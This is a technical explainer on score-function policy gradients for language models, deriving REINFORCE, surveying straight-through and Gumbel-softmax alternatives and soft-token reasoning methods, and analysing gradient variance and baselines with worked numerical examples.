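# Score-function policy gradients for language models: how one reward for a whole response becomes an update to every token

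## What is being optimised, and why does backpropagation stop at a sampled token?

Score-function policy gradient methods train a system that makes random choices, using only a number that measures how well those choices turned out. They are the usual form of reinforcement learning for large language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a person, a program or another model gives the response a reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable. The earliest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The best-known methods derived from it are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that these two dominate current training pipelines. PPO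 entered large-scale language-model training in 2022 with InstructGPT, which its developers tuned to human preferences. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that rewards from automatic answer-checking could substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

These methods are applied after a model has already learned to write. In the earlier stages of training, a text supplies the correct next token at every position. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and backpropagation (the chain rule, applied backwards from the loss to the weights) gives a derivative for every weight. In reinforcement learning there are no correct tokens to learn from. Yang and colleagues describe the signal as a delayed verdict on the finished response, such as whether the final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests. We can't treat that verdict as another loss and backpropagate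 from it, and the reason explains much of what is peculiar about the algorithms.

### From a prefix to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer index in a fixed vocabulary. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, write out the steps for an ordinary transformer. Each index selects one row of an embedding matrix. (Equivalently, a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere, multiplies the matrix.) The transformer turns these rows into output vectors, and a last matrix turns the final output vector into logits, one raw score ℓ_i for every entry i in the vocabulary. The softmax function makes probabilities out of the logits:

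p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends its index to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The rest of this section uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

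Some names now. The model with weights θ, seen as a probability distribution over the next token, is the policy π_θ. The prompt is x, the response is y, with tokens y_1 to y_T, and the prompt together with the tokens generated so far is the prefix, s_t. The last token y_T is normally a special one that marks the end of the response. Since the model draws each token given its prefix, the probability of a whole response is a product:

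π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | s_1) · π_θ(y_2 | s_2) · … · π_θ(y_T | s_T)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Training code works with the logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the model must generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but a single pass through the model gives all T probabilities once the response exists.

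### The reward and the objective

The sequence reward R(x, y) is one number for the finished response. Yang and colleagues classify rewards by where the supervision comes from. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. A rule-based or verifiable reward comes from a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running unit tests. A language model can also judge responses directly. The reward can be very crude. In the mathematics experiments of Butt and colleagues, a response earned 100 if a checking program accepted the answer, 10 if the answer was wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

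Training aims to make the average reward large. The objective is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

and for a single prompt the expectation is a sum over every possible response:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R(x, y)

The weights θ occur only in the probability. For a given text y, the reward R(x, y) is a constant: a correct proof earns the same however likely the model was to write it. (Many systems also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. That is a separate choice, with its own effect on each token.)

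Han and Hu describe generation as a Markov decision process, a model used in reinforcement learning in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the token to the prefix. The reward is zero at every step except the one that emits the end-of-sequence token, where it is R(x, y). The process then stays in a state with no further reward. In practice, a maximum length forces every response to end. The total reward over the steps therefore equals the sequence reward, so the objective is the same J(θ).

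This setting is unusual in reinforcement learning. A robot's environment responds unpredictably, but here, as Yang and colleagues note, all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. Lambert, in *Lecture 3* of a course on post-training, presents the token-level view alongside one that treats the entire response as a single action. Both views describe the same objective. The token-level view becomes useful when we want to estimate how promising a partial response is, which is what a value function does.

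### Where the chain rule breaks

To draw from the toy distribution, the software can pick a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.665, the token is "yes"; from there to 0.910 it is "no", and above that it is "maybe". If u = 0.80, for example, the token is "no". With u fixed, the token stays "no" as the logit of "yes" rises gradually from 2 to 2.1 and then to 2.5. At about 2.70, the probability of "yes" passes 0.80 and the token changes to "yes" in one jump.

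The sampled token is a step function of the logit. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path from the reward to a weight, and with an outcome reward every such path runs through the sampled tokens. The product therefore includes a factor that is zero or undefined, which makes the whole product zero or undefined. A thousand-token response has a thousand of these breaks, and each sampled token becomes part of the prefix for the next.

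The reward often blocks backpropagation too. A test suite's pass or fail result and a person's choice between two answers have no derivative with respect to the text. A reward model is a neural network, so it does have derivatives with respect to its input embeddings. But those embeddings are looked up from token indices that the policy sampled, so the derivatives can't be used to update the policy without a way to pass gradients through the sampling step.

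The *average* reward, J, has no such jumps. Suppose "no" earns a reward of 1 and the other two tokens earn 0. Then J is the probability of "no", 0.245. Raising the logit of "yes" from 2 to 2.1 lowers J to 0.229, and smaller changes in the logit give proportionally smaller changes in J. From the derivative of the softmax, the slope of J is 0.245 × (1 − 0.245) = 0.185 with respect to the logit of "no" and −0.665 × 0.245 = −0.163 with respect to the logit of "yes".

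For almost every fixed u, the slope of the reward is zero, so averaging these slopes over u also gives zero, even though the true slope of the expected reward is 0.185. The average is wrong because the reward changes only at the boundaries between tokens. Moving a logit moves those boundaries and changes the share of u values that produce each token, which a derivative at fixed u leaves out. The same reasoning applies to whole responses. J(θ) sums the products of π_θ(y | x) and R(x, y). Each π_θ(y | x) is a product of smooth functions of θ and each R(x, y) is a constant, so J(θ) is differentiable even when the reward is not.

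### Too many responses to add up

J is a smooth sum, so for a single token we could compute the sum and differentiate it, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond ReinMax*, a paper on networks with discrete internal variables, Wang and Bui (2026) give the exact gradient for one random choice among n options. They note that it requires n evaluations of the loss, which is already impractical when the loss is a large network.

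The number of possible responses of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2026) uses a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, there are 150,000^10, or about 6 × 10^51, possible responses of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A system scoring a billion of them per second would need more than 10^35 years to finish. At 8,192 tokens, a common limit for training on reasoning problems, the number of possible responses has over 42,000 digits. Most are gibberish with negligible probability, but nobody can list the ones that matter without sampling from the model.

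Training therefore estimates the gradient of J from a handful of sampled responses. An estimator is a rule for computing such an estimate from random samples. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true gradient. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between an individual estimate and that average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

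In the toy example, the true slope in the logit of "no" is 0.185. Differentiating at fixed u returns 0 every time, so that estimator has no variance, but its bias of −0.185 makes it useless. The score-function estimator, which comes from an identity for the derivative of a logarithm, returns 0.755 whenever the draw is "no" and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.185, so it has no bias, but single estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly twice the slope they estimate. Averaging a hundred independent draws cuts an estimator's standard deviation to a tenth but leaves its bias unchanged, which is why people who work on these estimators tend to treat the two separately.

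### Straight-through estimators

One response to the break is to pretend that it isn't there. The straight-through estimator samples an ordinary token on the way forward. On the way back it treats the sampling step as if it had passed the probabilities through unchanged. With d for the one-hot vector of the sampled token, the estimate of the gradient with respect to the logits is

(∂R/∂d) · (∂p/∂ℓ)

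where the second factor is the ordinary derivative of the softmax.

The formula contains ∂R/∂d, the slope of the reward as the one-hot vector changes, so the reward must also be defined for inputs such as "0.9 of one token and 0.1 of another". The objective J involves no such inputs. Two reward functions can therefore agree on every real token, and so have the same J, but differ in between and produce different straight-through estimates. In the toy example, where d_no is the entry of d for "no", both R = d_no and R = d_no² give 1 for "no" and 0 for the other tokens, so J has the same true slope of 0.185 for both. With the linear version, the straight-through estimate equals the true slope on every draw. With the squared version, it is 0.370 when the draw is "no" and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.090, about half the true slope.

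That fits an earlier result, cited by Wang and Bui, that the straight-through estimator is on average a first-order approximation to the true gradient. It replaces the difference in reward between two tokens with the slope at one of them, which is exact only when the reward is linear. A second-order version, ReinMax, has lower bias but higher variance. On a small network with discrete internal variables, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the plain straight-through estimator. Their own fix lowers the variance but reintroduces some of the bias.

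### Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation starts from an exact fact about sampling. Draw a number ξ_i for every token from the Gumbel distribution (take u uniform between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log u)), add it to the token's logit, and pick the token with the largest sum. This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which does not depend on θ. Picking the largest entry is still a staircase, though, so the relaxation replaces it with a softmax at temperature τ:

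ỹ_i = exp((ℓ_i + ξ_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + ξ_j)/τ)

The result is a "soft token", a vector of weights over the vocabulary that is differentiable with respect to every logit. Suppose the noise in the toy example is −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1, so the sums are 1.5, 2.2 and 0.1. At τ = 1, the soft token is 31% "yes", 62% "no" and 8% "maybe". At τ = 0.1, it is 99.9% "no".

The temperature trades bias against variance. The derivative of ỹ_no with respect to its own logit is ỹ_no(1 − ỹ_no)/τ. At τ = 1 this is 0.24 for the draw above and can never exceed 0.25. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.009 for the same draw, but it can reach 2.5 when two tokens nearly tie. A low temperature keeps the relaxed samples close to real tokens, so the bias is small, but the variance is high because most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a great deal. At τ = 0 the sample is a step function of the logits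 again. A high temperature keeps the derivatives moderate, but it optimises the reward of token mixtures that the model will never write in use.

The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator combines the two devices by using the hard token in the forward pass and the derivative of the soft token ỹ in the backward pass. In code this is onehot(argmax ỹ) − sg(ỹ) + ỹ, where sg passes a value on but blocks its derivative. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, and only the last term contributes a derivative in the backward pass.

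Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, trains a language model this way, passing reward gradients back through the generated tokens. Each soft token multiplies the embedding matrix to give a blended embedding, which becomes the next input to the model and later an input to the reward model. The reward model must therefore accept blended embeddings and share the policy's vocabulary. The backward pass runs through every generation step, so memory grows quickly, and Nel limits this by keeping only the 256 largest logits at each step. The straight-through version produces real text in the forward pass, so any reward function can score it. *GRADE* therefore presents the method as open to arbitrary reward functions, but learning from a reward this way also requires the gradient ∂R/∂d, which a compiler, for example, doesn't provide.

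In this small test, a four-billion-parameter model was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward.

| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, soft tokens throughout | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |

The straight-through version did best on both counts. The purely soft version had over a thousand times the gradient variance of REINFORCE, even though the same paper includes a proposition that, under mild conditions, a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than REINFORCE. The proof is only a sketch and assumes a smooth reward, and a reward model at the end of a long chain of transformer passes may not be smooth enough. Low variance also does not show that the average gradient points in the right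 direction. The paper is a single-author preprint on one task with an easily differentiable reward, so it would take much more evidence to extend the result to mathematics or code, where the reward is usually a program.

Reward gradients can also guide generation without changing the model's weights. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies them to diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds. The method adjusts the logits at those positions along the gradient of a reward model. According to the paper, earlier methods sacrificed either the reliability of the reward or the accuracy of the gradient, so it uses an adjustable blend of inputs, with a separate weight for each position. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the gradient of a reward model to help select tokens that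 steer a response, but notes that such token-level gradients "can be noisy or semantically inconsistent".

### Soft reasoning tokens, and what their gradients really are

Soft tokens have attracted more interest as a medium for reasoning. In *soft thinking*, the model feeds the probability-weighted mixture of all token embeddings into the next reasoning step instead of picking a token, then returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train models to reason this way, but they don't backpropagate the reward, though their descriptions can suggest that they do.

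Butt and colleagues observe that without sampling, the whole chain of reasoning is a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt, so one could in principle backpropagate through all of it. Doing so takes a great deal of computation, and Coconut, an earlier system that did it, stayed at six continuous steps. Backpropagation from a reward would still stop at the answer, because the model samples the answer and a program checks it.

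Butt and colleagues instead restore randomness by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each mixture h_t. The resulting noisy input h̃_t has log-density −‖h̃_t − h_t‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Because h_t depends on θ, this log-density has a gradient with respect to θ, which they multiply by the reward, so they never need the reward's derivative. This is REINFORCE with a noisy vector in place of a token, and it made chains of hundreds of soft tokens trainable. The trained models matched ordinary training with one attempt per problem and did better on average with 32. They worked best when they switched back to ordinary discrete tokens at test time.

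The case of Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, is easier to misread, because the method uses Gumbel-softmax and the paper speaks of a "Gumbel reparameterization trick". In a true reparameterised gradient, the noise ξ_i stays fixed, the perturbed value g_i = log p_i + ξ_i moves as θ moves, and the reward responds to the movement. SofT-GRPO stores g_i when it generates the response and holds *that* fixed. During the update it asks how probable the stored value is under the current weights, using the Gumbel log-density

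−(g_i − log p_i) − exp(−(g_i − log p_i))

and multiplies the gradient of this by a number that compares the response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Koriagin and colleagues, whose own method swaps the 150,000-way vocabulary for a smaller learned set of 12,000 to 24,000 directions and keeps the same training objective, state the point outright: within the update, only p_i depends on θ. It is a score-function estimator under another name.

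The gains over ordinary discrete training are modest for a single attempt (0.13 percentage points on average across three models) and larger for 32 attempts (2.19 points). The method is also sensitive to temperature. Zheng and colleagues set τ to 0.1, and training collapsed when they raised it to 0.25. They attribute the collapse to soft tokens drifting away from the embeddings used in pre-training.

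*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples several ordinary tokens independently at each reasoning step and combines their embeddings into one input, without adding noise. The log-probability of the combined token is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in it, and training multiplies this sum by the reward for the final answer. With a seven-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the method reached 20.6%, against 17.2% for reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens. Soft thinking with Gumbel noise and no training had reached 20.3%, so most of the advantage on that benchmark seems to come from the soft tokens rather than the gradient.

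## How does REINFORCE turn one reward into a gradient for every token?

REINFORCE rewrites the gradient of J(θ), a sum over every possible response, as an average over responses the model samples. A small batch is enough to estimate that average.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt x. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of the sum over responses is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y | x)

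We can't estimate this sum by sampling as it stands. Lambert gives the reason: we can draw responses from π_θ but not from its gradient, which isn't a probability distribution. (Its values can be negative, and over all responses they add up to zero.) The log-derivative identity gets round this. The derivative of log f is f′/f, so

∇π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

Substituting this puts a probability in front of every term, and a sum weighted by probabilities is an expectation:

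∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

The vector ∇log π_θ(y | x) is the score. It has one entry per weight, the rate at which the log-probability of the response rises as that weight increases. To estimate the expectation, training code samples N responses y_1 to y_N from the current policy and averages:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i R(x, y_i) · ∇log π_θ(y_i | x)

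The factor π_θ(y | x) does not appear in the estimate because each response y is already sampled with that probability. The estimate is unbiased for any N, even N = 1, as long as the responses come from the current policy.

The last step splits the response into tokens. Its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities, so the estimate from one response is

ĝ = R(x, y) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

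The reward multiplies the whole sum, and therefore every token's score, regardless of how much each token contributed to the reward. Text that a tool inserts into a response adds no term to the sum, because its probability given what came before doesn't depend on θ.

### Where the method comes from

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived REINFORCE for networks of units that make random choices. After each trial, every unit receives the same reward. Each unit then changes each of its weights by the product of a learning rate, the reward (minus an optional baseline) and the derivative of the log-probability of its output with respect to that weight. Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

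The same paper gives an episodic version of REINFORCE, for a series of choices with a single reward at the end. A language model's response is an episode of this kind. The algorithm adds up each weight's scores over the episode, then multiplies the total by the reward. Williams also showed that backpropagation can compute the scores in networks where only the output units are random, as in a transformer. This works because backpropagation starts from the log-probability of the sampled token, which is a smooth function of the weights, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the sampling step.

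The policy gradient theorem puts the result in terms of individual decisions. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it for general decision processes. For a language model, it becomes

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s_t) · Q(s_t, a)]

where a runs over the vocabulary and Q(s_t, a) is the average final reward if the model appends a to the prefix and then continues with its current policy. A change in θ also changes which prefixes the model reaches, yet the formula has no term for this. It doesn't need one, because the Q of an earlier token already includes that token's effect on everything after it. To get back to REINFORCE, replace the sum over the vocabulary with the one sampled token, and replace Q with the reward that the response actually received. Lan, in *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO*, uses the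 theorem to relate the objectives of newer language-model algorithms to one another.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B. Each position has its own logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability of A. That probability is 0.6 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, regardless of the first token. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise.

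The average reward J is then 0.6. Its slope is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the first logit and 0 in the second, so the true gradient is (0.24, 0). The score at each position is 1 − P(A) if the token is A and −P(A) if it is B. With four possible responses, we can write out everything the estimator might return:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Scores | REINFORCE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.18 | 1 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) |
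| AB | 0.42 | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| BA | 0.12 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0) |
| BB | 0.28 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.3) | (0, 0) |

The first entry averages 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second averages 0.18 × 0.7 − 0.42 × 0.3 = 0, so the estimator has the right mean. Its variance is 0.0384 in the first entry and 0.126 in the second, so the update is noisier for the second token, even though that token doesn't affect the reward.

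After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of A at the second position rises from 0.30 to 0.46 if the model wrote AA, and falls to 0.24 if it wrote AB. In both cases, the probability of A at the first position, which does affect the reward, rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Why the reward can go to tokens that don't matter

At any prefix, the score of the next token averages to zero. Weighting each token's score by its probability and applying the log-derivative identity in reverse gives

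Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) · ∇log π_θ(a | s_t) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose the choice at position t makes no difference to the expected reward. Then Q(s_t, a) is the same for every a and factors out of the sum, so the token's average contribution is that number times zero. The update from a single response still pushes the token's probability up or down, but these pushes cancel on average over many responses. This holds only if the choice also has no effect on the reward through later tokens. A word that adds no reward itself but leads the model into a better argument has a higher Q, so REINFORCE will reinforce it on average. Williams describes such algorithms as working by measuring the correlation between variations in a unit's behaviour and variations in the reward.

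Because each token's score averages to zero, we can also drop some rewards. If a response earns rewards along the way, any reward that arrived before token t is already fixed when the model chooses token t, so its product with that token's score also averages to zero. We can therefore multiply each score by only the rewards that come after it, which leaves the mean unchanged and usually reduces the variance. In the two-token example, if the checker gave the reward right after seeing the first token, the variance of the second token's update would fall from 0.126 to 0, because no reward would follow it. Language-model training mostly can't do this, since the reward comes after the last token.

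Updates that cancel on average can still change the policy permanently, because each noisy step changes the policy that produces the next sample. Williams discusses a simple relative of REINFORCE with two actions, which updates the action probabilities directly. It always ends up choosing one action every time, and there is some chance that this is the worse action, even though its average movement is always towards the better one. He compares it to a biased random walk between absorbing barriers. If we ran that algorithm on our second token, where the choice doesn't affect the reward, noise alone would give it a 0.3 probability of settling permanently on A and a 0.7 probability of settling permanently on B.

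### The loss as coded

Deep-learning libraries minimise a loss, so the code needs a scalar whose gradient is −ĝ. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, goes through the steps. After one pass over the finished text, the code shifts the logits by one place, since those at each position predict the *next* token. It then takes the logarithm of the softmax and picks out the entry for the token that actually came next. A mask removes the prompt, which the policy didn't write. In outline:

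```
logp = log_prob_of_each_token(model, text)    # batch × positions
logp = (logp * response_mask).sum(dim=-1)     # one number per response
loss = -(reward.detach() * logp).mean()
```

Calling `detach` makes the library treat the reward as a constant. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes forgetting the mask. Training still runs without it, but prompt tokens contribute to the gradient.

Without the reward, this is the ordinary supervised loss. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) accordingly interpret the GRPO objective as a weighted cross-entropy in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. When rewards are 0 or 1, a REINFORCE step has the same direction as a supervised step on only the responses that passed.

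Unlike supervised training on a fixed set of texts, REINFORCE trains on responses sampled from the current policy. If every response earned a reward of 1, the loss would look the same as a supervised loss, but its gradient would average zero because the scores average zero over the policy's own samples. Supervised training would keep pulling the model towards the fixed texts. Only the gradient of the REINFORCE loss at the current weights is meaningful, so the loss value can't be used to track progress. Once the weights change, the simple formula needs a new batch sampled from the updated policy.

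REINFORCE and supervised training also treat rare correct answers differently. In the earlier example, the model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If both "yes" and "maybe" earn a reward of 1, the true gradient of J with respect to the three logits is (0.163, −0.185, 0.022). The component for "yes" is over seven times the component for "maybe" because the model samples "yes" more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.726, while that of "maybe" *falls* to 0.085 even though it is correct. Supervised training on equal numbers of the two answers would give the gradient (−0.165, −0.245, 0.410), which moves probability from "yes" to "maybe".

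*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) derives this contrast for softmax policies and argues that REINFORCE gradually concentrates probability on the dominant answer. Better estimation wouldn't prevent this, because the step raised the average reward from 0.755 to 0.811 and J does not depend on which correct answer the model gives.

### From one token down to the weights

For the sampled token, with one-hot vector d and probability vector p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logits is d − p. REINFORCE multiplies it by the reward:

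gradient with respect to the logits = R · (d − p)

If the model samples "no" and earns 1, the gradient is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). The 0.755 matches the score-function estimate from the earlier single-token example. The entries sum to zero. The update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability.

The logits come from a last matrix W, which multiplies the transformer's final hidden state h. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) follows the gradient one layer further down, to a matrix of the same shape as W. It is an outer product:

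gradient with respect to W = R · (d − p) hᵀ

Each row belongs to one vocabulary entry and is a multiple of h. If h is (0.5, −1), the row for "no" is (0.378, −0.755), the row for "yes" is (−0.333, 0.665), and the row for "maybe" is (−0.045, 0.090). After the update, a hidden state similar to h will give "no" a higher logit and the other two lower ones. Williams's rule for a unit that outputs 0 or 1 has the same form. It subtracts the probability of a 1 from the output and multiplies the result by the input.

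To reach the layers below, backpropagation also needs the gradient with respect to h. This is R times the difference between the sampled token's row of W and the average of all rows weighted by p. Sutton and colleagues give the score of a softmax policy in this form, as the features of the chosen action minus the policy's average features. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule through the rest of the transformer, including its computations at earlier positions, which affect the prediction at position t through attention. Unlike in the two-token example, where each position has its own logit, all positions in a real model share the same weights, so their gradients add up and one token's update can change another token's probability.

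Many training runs save memory by using low-rank adapters. They freeze the original matrix W and train two smaller matrices, U and M, so that the model uses W + UM. U has only a few columns, and M has the same number of rows. If G is the gradient W would have if it were trained, the gradient for U is GMᵀ and the gradient for M is UᵀG. The reward and the logit gradient are used as before.

### Why confident tokens barely move

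In the vector d − p, the sampled token's entry is 1 minus its probability, and the other entries sum to the negative of that. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.99, its entry is 0.01, and no other entry is larger in magnitude. If the probability was 0.05, the entry is 0.95, so the same reward pushes that token's logit 95 times as hard.

Yang, Luo and colleagues extend this result to the network's internal layers. They prove that the size of the gradient with respect to any layer's activations has upper and lower bounds proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. The constants in those bounds are products over all the layers above, so the gap between the bounds could be very wide in a deep model, which makes the measurements stronger evidence than the proof. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model training on logic puzzles, the gradient norm over all the weights was roughly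 proportional to 1 minus the probability.

This is compatible with *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, which finds that high-probability tokens get larger updates when averaged over sampling. Yang, Luo and colleagues measure the update from a token once the model has sampled it. A token with probability 0.01 gets a gradient of 0.99 on its own logit when it is sampled, but that happens only about once in a hundred draws. Unlikely tokens therefore produce rare, large updates, which add variance to the gradient estimate.

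The squared length of d − p, averaged over the tokens the model might have sampled at a position, is 1 − Σ_i p_i². This is 0 where the model is certain and close to 1 where it spreads its probability over many tokens, so undecided positions dominate the gradient. *GMTS* (2026) finds the corresponding pattern in the full gradient. The size of a token's score rises with the entropy at its position, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

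### How variance grows with length

Every extra token adds another score for the reward to multiply, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting variance. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the mean squared length of each token's score is at most some constant C, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate for a response of T tokens is at most C · T.

The proof uses the zero-mean property again. Squaring the sum of scores gives the square of each score plus a product for every pair. For a pair at positions j and t, with j earlier, the prefix s_t fixes the score at j, and the score at t averages zero given that prefix, so their product averages zero. Only the T squares remain on average, and multiplying the squared sum by a squared reward of at most 1 can't increase it. If every token instead receives a bounded reward, the total can be as large as T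 times that bound. Squaring the total adds a factor of T², so the bound grows as T³.

C · T is a ceiling, so the variance could in principle grow more slowly. The two-token example does grow linearly if we lengthen it with more irrelevant tokens, each with P(A) = 0.3 and its own logit. Each adds 0.126 to the variance, and the true gradient still has length 0.24. Wei and colleagues give an approximation for the expected cosine similarity between an estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For an unbiased estimator and a batch of B independent responses, it is

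1 / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν is the variance for one response divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With two tokens, ν is 2.9, and 16 responses give a cosine of about 0.92. With a thousand tokens, ν is about 2,190 and the cosine falls to 0.09. It would take around 12,000 responses to get back to 0.92.

That calculation assumes every token is equally uncertain, but uncertainty varies between tokens in real text. If the 999 irrelevant tokens each had P(A) = 0.99, the total variance would be about 6 instead of 126. The variance therefore depends more on the number of uncertain tokens than on the total number of tokens.

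The cross terms between pairs of tokens cancel in the squared sum of scores, but they needn't cancel once the reward multiplies it, because the reward can depend on several tokens together. *COPC* (2026) gives the exact variance of a response's gradient as the sum of the token variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between tokens. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) ignore those covariances to argue that variance is proportional to response length. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by sampling 128 responses to one mathematics question, computing a gradient for each, and measuring its squared distance from the average gradient. This squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. The main plot covers only that question and the last layer's attention matrices, though an appendix has further examples, and the gradients already included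 a group-average baseline. The result supports linear growth as a working assumption but doesn't establish how large the covariances are elsewhere.

Larger batches reduce the variance, but the model has to generate every response in full. According to Lambert, adding more data to a batch helps little beyond thousands of examples in supervised training, and beyond millions of game steps for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. Williams had already found the episodic version of REINFORCE "especially slow" in his simulations, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

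## How much noise can a baseline remove without biasing the gradient?

Plain REINFORCE multiplies every token's score by the raw reward. If a model already solves an easy prompt nine times in ten, each correct answer still gets the full push of a reward of 1, although it tells us very little. A baseline is a number b that the training code subtracts from the reward first:

ĝ = (R(x, y) − b) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

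The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much the response's reward exceeds the policy's average reward on that prompt. A failed response with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the gradient under plain REINFORCE, but with a positive baseline, the update makes that response less likely.

### Why the subtraction is free, and when it isn't

The score of the whole response is S = ∇log π_θ(y | x). Subtracting a baseline b from the reward subtracts b · S from the gradient estimate. If b is the same for every possible response, the average of that term is b times the mean of S. The mean of S is zero because each token's score averages to zero at any prefix, so the expected gradient does not change for any b. The baseline can also be random, as long as it is independent of the response it applies to. It may come from earlier batches or from other responses to the same prompt.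 A separate baseline for token t may also depend on the prefix s_t.

A baseline that depends on the sampled token itself breaks the argument, because b no longer factors out of the average. With b(a) for the baseline used when the token is a, the removed term averages

Σ_a b(a) · ∇π_θ(a | s_t)

which is the gradient of the average baseline. Training then improves the reward minus the baseline instead of the reward. Take the two-token example from the previous section, where the first token is A with probability 0.6 and A earns the reward. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 after an A and 0 after a B. The estimate for the first logit becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 0 for B, which averages 0.12, half the true slope of 0.24. A baseline equal to the reward itself would remove all the variance and the whole gradient with it.

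Some baselines bias the gradient in ways that are hard to spot. For example, subtracting the average reward of past responses of the same length introduces bias because the model's tokens determine the length. The policy would get no credit for moving towards lengths with higher average rewards.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the baseline as a control variate, a standard device for estimating averages by sampling. To estimate the average of f, subtract a quantity φ whose average you already know. The variance becomes

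Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ)

which is smaller than Var(f) whenever twice the covariance exceeds the variance of φ. Here f is R · S and φ is b · S, with a known average of zero.

### The gradient as a covariance

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since S averages to zero, the second part drops out, and Han and Hu use this to write the policy gradient as

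∇J(θ) = E[R · S] = Cov(R, S)

A weight's entry in the gradient is positive if the responses that increasing the weight would make more likely tend to get above-average rewards. In the two-token example, the second token's score is independent of the reward, so their covariance is zero, and so is that token's gradient.

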